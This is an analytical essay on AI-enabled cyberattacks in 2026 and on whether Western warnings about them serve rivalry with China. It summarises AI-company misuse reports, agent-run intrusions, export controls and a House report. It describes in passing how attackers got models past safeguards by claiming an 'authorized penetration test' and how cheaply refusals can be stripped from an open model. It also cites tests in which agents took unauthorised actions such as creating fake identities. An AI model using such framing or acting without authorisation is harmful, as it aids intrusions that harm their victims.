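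The missing evidence matters most for the claim about China. Anthropic had records of what the users typed and what Claude did, so it was well placed to know that someone had misused its product, and admitting this was embarrassing. Outsiders therefore have reason to accept that the campaign took place. But those records would not by themselves show who employed the users, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for who was behind it.

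### Later support

Anthropic published more evidence for its later cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), including network addresses, hackers' aliases and some reasons for its attributions. It said that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". It now called that campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than its original wording, but it did not say that it had changed its mind.

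An attack on Taiwan is better evidence that such campaigns are possible, because the victim confirmed part of the account. In July 2026 hackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days, according to the Israeli security company Dream. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The hackers told the model that this was an "authorized penetration test", much the same trick as in 2025. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that intruders had used AI agents against government agencies, but did not say who was responsible and reported no disruption.

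Press reports said the hackers were suspected of having links to China. Dream could not tell which model they had used. The Taiwanese case makes Anthropic's account of the method more believable, but it does not help confirm who ran the earlier campaign.

### From research assistant to operator

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that hackers were using its models to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from them. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), which tracks hackers, similarly reported in February that attackers had used AI in late 2025 mainly to save time on researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Its examples came from Iran, North Korea, Russia and China.

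By May, Google had identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that an attacker had developed with AI, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Criminals had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought it might have prevented this by finding the flaw first and working with the software's maker. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in an administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred from the code's style that a model had helped develop it. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. A person could imitate that style, although a criminal would have little reason to do so.

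The same Google report describes hacking linked to several governments. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Suspected Chinese hackers used agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with malware that an AI model had padded with useless code to disguise its purpose, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one program.

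The most extensive state operation in Anthropic's 2026 report was Russian as well. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer did. The group also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described separately in July.

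Criminals committed some of the largest thefts described in the same report. Anthropic suspected that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work much like temporary passwords, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Another used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

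The Chinese case in the report is harder to classify. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and set Claude to look for new flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic called it an espionage operation, but also wrote that the operators concentrated their hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims", which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been students building a portfolio, contractors in training or criminals.

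In November Google reported another first. Its analysts had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a program connected to several models (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The program compared popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it "without a human in the loop". Notes in its configuration were in Russian, and the victims seemed to be mainly French websites. One note called the project a pilot, but the server also held data stolen from victims.

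These cases are a poor guide to which country uses AI most. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. Lee points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not publish reports on criminal use of their products, and private use of an open-weight model leaves no company records.

### Faster attacks, with the same methods

The clearest benefit to attackers is speed. Google described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who concluded that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that they had benefited from it.

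In October, Microsoft made the stronger claim that AI had cut the time attackers need once inside a system to minutes, and that attackers had gained the advantage over defenders (Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*). This is compatible with the NCSC's view that defenders will keep the structural advantage if Microsoft was describing the present and the NCSC meant what defenders could achieve with enough investment. Microsoft (2026) was more measured in its own report, writing that agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle".

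An intruder's speed would matter to the hospital with the remote-access server. Someone who reads the alerts in the morning may still stop an intruder who needs two days to get from that server to the patient records, but if the intruder needs only twenty minutes, the hospital has to respond automatically or have staff on duty all night.

Google's analysts also wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Attackers have started using several open-source agent tools that security testers use to probe clients' networks. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Google thinks these tools currently favour speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier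 to catch.

Faster attacks may still fail more often. Lee reports that, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing research and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. This is evidence of more attempts but not of more break-ins, and the groups might have expanded without AI. None of these companies published a comparison that would settle the matter, such as the success rates of similar hackers with and without AI. AI probably lets each hacker attack more victims, because it saves so much labour, but nobody has measured how many more.

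### What Chinese hackers did without AI

Chinese state-linked groups were breaking into important networks on a large scale before AI agents could help them. American agencies said in February 2024 that one such group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its targets included communications, energy, transport and water systems. The hackers mostly used valid accounts and the victims' own administrative tools, so they left little malicious software to find. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, because much of the access had little value for spying.

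Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telecommunications networks, collected call records and other communications data. The FBI said in August 2025 that the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. In an advisory that month, American and allied agencies said the hackers had succeeded by using publicly known flaws. The agencies had not observed them using any zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

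The newest case involves a group called QTFY. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two of the group's systems, QScan, which searched for weaknesses in networks around the world, and QTRouter, which hid the hackers' location. The group worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, according to an FBI affidavit that Uren (2026) cites in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*. Lee adds that the company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army.

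Attackers broke into or tried to break into organisations including the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (GovTech Review's *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms* (2026)). CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports more than 300 targeted organisations worldwide. Some attempts failed, including a scan of an American election system in June 2026.

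The American government published more evidence in this case than it has for most of its warnings about AI. An FBI agent swore to the facts in an affidavit, a court authorised the seizures, and the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) alerted other organisations to the group's methods. But a court that authorises a seizure usually hears only the government's side, and nobody had tested the evidence at a trial.

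China denied the accusation the next day. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", and accused the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure, as Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear*. China has also denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon, but in April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked those intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which American participants took as an indirect admission.

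This history shows that Chinese hackers are good at getting into infrastructure, but not that AI helped them. QTFY started in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and built QScan, an automated system for scanning the world's networks with ordinary software. A large automated campaign in 2026 could therefore be the work of a system like QScan, and investigators need evidence beyond automation before they attribute it to AI.

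These groups already had plenty of flaws to exploit and could stay hidden for years, so a contractor with hundreds of targets would probably gain more from an AI model that sorts stolen data and moves through networks without supervision than from new zero-days.

### Exploitation has risen, but less than discovery

Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by two thirds (Greig (2026), in *Google*). These figures, from September, seem to contradict Martin's report in November that experts had not seen a "corresponding rise in exploitation" as people found more flaws.

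Much of the conflict disappears if "corresponding" means "equally large". The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August, and attackers exploited well under one per cent of them. Google may also see attacks abroad that the NCSC does not. Some coverage made the rise in exploitation sound steeper by using a different comparison. The standfirst of Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent, which matches the change from January to August rather than the change from 2025.

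The number of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't measure the number of victims, because a spy might use one flaw against a single embassy, whereas WannaCry used one to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. The NCSC's caseload comes closer to measuring harm, and it moved in the opposite direction to the number of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
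| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month, worldwide (Greig) | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | +113% |
| Zero-days exploited per month (Markovic) | 8 on average in 2025 | 22 in August 2026 | +175% |
| All exploited vulnerabilities per month (from Greig's totals) | 10.6 on average in 2025 | 17.6 on average, January–August 2026 | +67% |
| Reports to the NCSC, year to August | 1,727 in 2025 | 1,831 in 2026 | +6% |
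| Cases in which the NCSC gave support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents in Britain | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The zero-day figure compares one month with a yearly average, so it may exaggerate the trend. Google's analysts attributed the rise in exploitation over the whole period mainly to attacks on flaws that already had patches, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They said "it is possible" that attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits.

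The fall in nationally significant incidents is so large that the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. Earlier in 2026, Horne said the agency was handling four a week, a rate that would produce 80 in less than five months. News reports also disagree about the rate of attacks on infrastructure. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) gives more than 200 incidents in the year to May, with states responsible for about 75 per cent. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives 200 between January and May, and its headline attributes all of them to states. Computer Weekly's dates imply more than twice the rate that The Record's do.

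Financial losses are also hard to interpret. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. Ransomware payments fell by about a third in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Both changes came before criminals had capable AI agents, so even a steep rise in losses in 2026 would not show that AI caused it.

### The PHP scare

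On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that month that researchers had reported the flaws after checking the code with OpenAI and Google models. The episode, which people called PHP2Shell, had every element of the warnings, since AI had helped to find flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, and attackers could now study the patches to work out how to exploit them.

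Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would exploit them before they were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation by that date.

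AI may have hindered attackers too. In November Google's analysts complained of a flood of AI-generated exploits "that are claimed to work but don't", and gave the PHP flaws as an example. Such code wastes the time of both defenders and any criminals who try to use it.

The PHP case was unusually favourable for defenders because the danger was widely known within hours and large organisations were willing to take their sites partly offline. A flaw in the hospital's remote-access software would get much less attention. The episode shows that a dangerous flaw and capable AI don't always lead to disaster, but it is weak evidence of how often defenders will react so well.

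### Why harm has not kept pace

One explanation is that the attacks are still to come. In the misuse cases Anthropic published in September, the hackers had used its weaker models, not Mythos, which had caused such alarm in April. Nobody could download a model comparable to Mythos in hacking ability until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Criminals also need time to build tools around a model and learn how to use them. This explanation fits the order of events well, since attackers moved from asking AI for advice to running agents within about a year.

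Faster defence explains part of the gap. Google may have prevented the mass attack that criminals planned with their AI-made zero-day, and website owners acted quickly over PHP. But Google found that the growth in exploitation came mainly from flaws that had patches, so some defenders are not keeping up.

Poor detection could hide a good deal of spying, but not a large wave of ransomware. Volt Typhoon went unnoticed in some networks for years, and even an investigator who finds an intruder may see no sign of which AI model helped, as in Taiwan. Ransomware criminals, by contrast, have to contact the victim to get paid, and a hospital cannot easily conceal that its computers have stopped working. The low count of AI-enabled attacks is therefore more reassuring about extortion than about espionage.

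The warnings may also overestimate the danger by assuming that a shortage of vulnerabilities was the main thing holding attackers back. Many criminals already had more unpatched servers and stolen passwords than they could use. A thousand new flaws in the Linux kernel would change little for them, and they would still have to find a victim who could pay, negotiate with that victim and launder the money. AI agents that carry out break-ins help such gangs more, which is why the ShinyHunters cases are more worrying than the number of newly found flaws.

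The delay and the overestimate probably both contribute, and 2027 should help show which matters more. If the delay is the main reason, break-ins through recently patched flaws should rise sharply in the months after November 2026, especially at organisations that are slow to update, and ransomware should rise too. If criminals have had a model as capable as Mythos for a year and neither has risen, it will be much harder to argue that the attacks are merely delayed.

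## What is the case that the warnings serve rivalry with China?

Someone can accept that hackers use AI and still think that Western governments are using the danger against China. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. The agencies that issue the warnings belong to states that openly compete with China over AI.
2. Those states warn about AI at about the same time as they take measures that disadvantage China.
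3. They accuse China of more than they have shown.
4. They are building the kind of AI hacking tools that they warn about.

Critics conclude that the warnings serve the rivalry, which could mean either that the warnings help the United States and its allies compete with China or that officials issue them for that purpose. The first claim is easier to prove, because a warning can help a country compete even if the officials who wrote it only wanted to protect hospitals.

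Chinese officials and state media make most of this argument, but people with no loyalty to Beijing make parts of it too. They include researchers at a British foreign policy institute, American lawyers and a writer for a conservative American magazine. Some of them are more annoyed by how Washington treats its allies than by how it treats China.

### Premise 1: the issuers compete with China

American officials speak openly about the rivalry. In June a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, called the United States the leader in "the global AI race" and said that President Trump was "committed to ensuring America's technological dominance", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, described the strategic environment in terms of great powers in testimony to a House subcommittee in April (Rudd, 2026, *Opening Statement*).

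The idea of a race shapes what officials count as a threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, many in Washington came to believe that AI as capable as people was close and that whichever country built it first would dominate for good. An official who believes this will see a security problem in almost any Chinese advance, even a commercial one such as a cheaper customer-service chatbot.

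Rivalry with China can give officials a reason to play down a danger as well as to exaggerate it. Axios reports that Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The models that caused the most alarm in the spring and early summer were American, so the NSA was warning about its own country's leading products when it signed a statement in June about the dangers of frontier models.

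The allies also have their own interests. On 14 June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of American AI that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Eight days later the head of Canada's cyber security centre signed the Five Eyes statement. Canada might have signed out of loyalty to the alliance, but its government was doing little to promote American AI that month.

Some Chinese critics of the AI race accept that the danger is real. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*, lists cybersecurity among the three areas where AI's risks are most evident. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that the struggle for dominance is displacing talks about those risks. In another article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao proposes that the two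 countries create better channels to tell each other about major AI incidents.

### Premise 2: the June export-control order

Ten days before the Five Eyes statement, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could cover those employees because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

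| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order asking AI companies to submit new models for government testing voluntarily |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
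| 22 June | The Five Eyes agencies publish their statement |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

China was part of the official reason for the controls on Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A critic could reasonably take that as a sign that the government was concerned about more than hacking.

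But the order also covered Britons and Canadians, which would have been unnecessary if it were meant only for China and Russia. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) from Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute. Chatham House named anxiety about China's access as one of several motives behind American policy and criticised the policy as protectionist. It also warned that sharing the best models only with "trusted partners" would make countries outside the group fear for their own cybersecurity, so their complaint is that Washington is leaving them exposed to a real danger.

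The order may not have kept anything useful from China. Officials acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, a Chinese hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

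Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. A tester at Britain's AISI had written on 9 June that his team took only a few hours to get harmful answers out of Fable 5, and that with two more days' work they could sometimes make it carry out several malicious steps as an agent. SiliconANGLE (2026), which reports this, says it was unclear whether the British work had influenced the order. The Amazon report is also harder to dismiss as hostile because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

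Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency review. The lack of a review makes it less likely that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies planned the order and the Five Eyes statement together, though officials can coordinate without a formal review.

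A feud with Anthropic is another possible explanation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. Just Security, an American legal publication, also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. If officials wanted to keep such abilities from China, it made little sense to leave OpenAI's models unrestricted. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, however, said the government used export controls as a last resort because Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.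 Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, which makes it less likely that the government acted only out of hostility to Anthropic.

Whatever its motive, the order was a poor way to compete with China. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (Axios, 2026, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected some of them to see Chinese models as "an attractive back-up". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and software has few.

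The gap of only ten days between the order and the Five Eyes statement is weak evidence of a plan against China. Both came soon after AI companies released models that were much better at hacking, which is enough to explain the timing. In the statement, the agencies did not endorse the order or tell companies to avoid Chinese AI.

### Premise 2: the House report on Chinese models

The critics have a much better example in the report that two House committees published on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the inquiry in April to examine the "national security and cybersecurity risks" of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*). One of the committees announced the results under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies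 Addicted to Chinese AI Models" (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *Joint Investigation Report*).

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees found about three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

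In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also cite the Chinese company DJI, whose cheap drones became common in police departments and on farms before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

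The comparison with Huawei works for the economics but less well for the security risk. Huawei could continue to service and update the equipment it had sold. Airbnb runs its copies of Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or kept a contract with a Chinese developer. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because someone can copy it, rename it and build it into another product. They are right, but a model may be easier to remove. DoorDash told them that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost at once.

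Some of the evidence does concern hacking. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees cite an estimate that, for about $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a real case of harm done with Chinese tools, but they do not show that the Chinese state was involved.

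The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But by their own account, Zhipu's model matched an American one from five months earlier, a gap only one month shorter. In October, Epoch AI still estimated the gap at six to seven months.

The recommendations are the best evidence of rivalry. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve of them. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, keep lists of the AI models inside products, and build an American open-weight alternative. Keeping a Chinese model such as Qwen out of a power station would protect the station from any hidden faults in the model. For example, the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically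 sensitive subjects. But the ban would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded Chinese model to attack the station.

The American alternative could even help that criminal. If the danger is that anyone can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, an equally capable American model with open weights would be just as dangerous, though it would win back customers. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that the chairmen asked the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers, and to use those developers' products. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That article appeared two days before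 the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory about Chinese distillation.

The agencies can reply that they do not control Congress. The committees began their inquiry before either the June statement or the September advisory, so neither warning prompted it. The chairmen did use the advisory as evidence, which shows that politicians can use a warning to support a trade policy, but not that the agencies wrote it for that purpose. The agencies did weaken their defence by saying that American technological leadership was under threat.

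It is also reasonable to argue that commercial dependence is a security risk. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI would give Beijing leverage and its intelligence services more systems to attack, even if Chinese officials did nothing to cause this. Beijing has limited leverage over a company that already has a copy of a model, but the company may want the next version. The chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

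The White House also held back from some measures against China. The chairmen published their report hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. That week Reuters reported that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because stricter rules might anger industry or Beijing. By July the Commerce Department had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Washington think tank cited by S&P Global. Some American politicians use warnings about Chinese AI to help American companies, but the administration has often put good relations with Beijing first.

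### Premise 3: China is accused of more than the evidence shows

Mao Ning gave the best-known version of this complaint on 4 November, in response to the NCSC's annual review. She called Britain's claims "new wine" in an "old bottle", according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She meant that Britain was using the familiar accusation of hacking to try to hold back China's AI industry.

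Chinese officials had used the same argument all year. In July her colleague Lin Jian rejected American and Paraguayan claims about Chinese hackers, saying Washington was using cybersecurity as a pretext to smear China. He urged other countries not to become "geopolitical tools" (Global Times, 2026, *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes*). In September Mao called the distillation allegations "unfounded" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (China Daily, 2026, *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*). People's Daily Online described talk of a "China AI threat" as a new version of the old "China threat" story.

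Mao has a point about the new accusations. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, but outsiders have not seen evidence of that specific intention. The American agencies likewise gave little evidence in September for their view that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the distillation.

But American agencies have published detailed evidence about QTFY and Volt Typhoon. A reader who finds that evidence convincing has some reason to expect Chinese hackers to use AI to save work, as Russian hackers and ordinary criminals have done.

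Mao asked Britain for evidence of its claims about China's intentions but offered none for her own claim that Britain wanted to suppress China's AI industry. Advising British companies to back up their data does not obviously serve that aim. In the September remarks that China Daily quotes, she did not address any specific allegation, such as which American models Moonshot had queried or how.

The premise fails for the June statement, in which the agencies accused no country. They were willing to name China that month when they had a specific accusation to make. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) pointed out that less than three weeks earlier, the Five Eyes had warned that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn.

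Berger, who writes for *The American Conservative*, had a different objection to the June statement. He quoted the *Financial Times*, which said the agencies were "de facto outlining an arms race between targets and adversaries" without explaining what Western governments were doing to protect people. He also cited civil libertarians' fear that governments could turn AI security tools against journalists and dissidents. These criticisms concern the agencies' remedy and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

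Exaggeration is easier to find in how politicians used the agencies' claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies had copied American models, "likely" with their government's awareness. In the House report two months later, the chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The agencies had alleged copying by companies, which the chairmen described as theft by the Chinese state. The chairmen do show that Beijing has a policy of supporting open models, since China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That is evidence of a commercial strategy, which Washington also has.

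### Premise 4: the accusers build what they warn against

In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware) says about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency. They were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). The *Financial Times* relied on people familiar with the arrangement and could not establish whether the employees were helping with live operations. One person close to the matter said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

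In July the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* cited this as evidence that the United States was speeding up the "militarization" of frontier AI (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*). In November, according to Guo and Li, Xiao Xinguang, the chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, used it to question the West's motives. He said that Western institutions had identified these hacking abilities first and then accused China of wanting them. In his view, the West wants to remain able to launch AI attacks "at any time" while denying its targets the right to develop deterrents and countermeasures.

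Guo and Li also mention an August Reuters report that AISI had caught agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised actions in tests, including creating fake online identities. The tests show that American models can act without authorisation, but they are not evidence that Britain was building a weapon. AISI disclosed the results itself, which a government trying to hide such abilities would have avoided.

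Xiao Xinguang's charge of double standards is stronger. On 22 June, about two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, the NSA's cybersecurity director signed a statement that "adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively". The statement did not mention that the NSA was reportedly doing the same. A Chinese hospital administrator has as much reason to worry about state hackers as a British one, but Western warnings are of little use to the Chinese administrator in judging that danger.

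The claim about deterrence fits export controls better than the warnings. The June order would have kept Mythos from Chinese users, including defenders. Advice to patch can help Chinese organisations too, because they run much of the same software as American ones and can usually install the same updates. Each flaw a software maker repairs leaves the NSA one fewer to use against China. The agency may keep some flaws undisclosed, but its public advice still makes part of its own work harder. That makes the warning more credible by the test of statements against interest.

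The NSA's reported use of Mythos also supports what the agencies say about the danger. An organisation with its own expert hackers would be unlikely to bring in half a dozen engineers for a model that did not help. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that Rudd had told him Mythos had broken into "almost all" the classified systems on which it was tested, within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no agency had publicly confirmed this, and Warner's second-hand account does not include how much access the model started with. AISI's published tests are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

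If American spies find such a model useful, Chinese spies probably will too. The NSA reportedly assumed that America's adversaries would use such tools, and Chinese officials who read about the NSA's work have the same reason to build their own. That work therefore makes it more believable that China will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, as the NCSC forecast, although the NCSC did not mention the NSA's work in its forecast.

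### Do the premises show that the warnings are false?

The first premise is true, and the fourth probably is, if the *Financial Times* had its facts right. The second holds for the House report and is consistent with the September advisory, but the June order hurt American sales and cut off allies. The third holds for some claims about what the Chinese government knows or intends, and for the way politicians have repeated them, but it does not apply to the June statement.

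A reader who accepts all four premises should give the agencies' word less weight, but the premises don't make the warnings false. The tests of Kimi and Mythos would have had the same results whatever the NSA wanted. The fourth premise makes the danger more likely to be real.

The evidence that the warnings are exaggerated is limited. To show that the NCSC overstates China's intentions, a critic would need evidence about those intentions. Without it, the NCSC's estimate could be too high, too low or about right. Exaggeration by the House chairmen is easier to detect because readers can compare their wording with the advisory and the dates they cite.

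The claim that the warnings are useful to their issuers is well supported for the September advisory, which would help American companies keep Chinese competitors from copying them. The case is weaker for the NCSC's review, which attacked China's reputation but gave advice that would not reduce any Chinese company's sales. It is weakest for the June statement. If a hospital follows the statement's advice and takes its old remote-access server off the internet, this mainly hurts would-be intruders, possibly including the NSA.

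## What does China's government say about the same danger?

China's government also warns that AI is making hacking easier and cheaper, and the models it names are American. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called two of them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. In October two ministries proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code. Beijing and the Five Eyes agencies therefore largely agree about what AI can do but disagree about whose hackers to fear.

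### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen published his article on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists his six risks:

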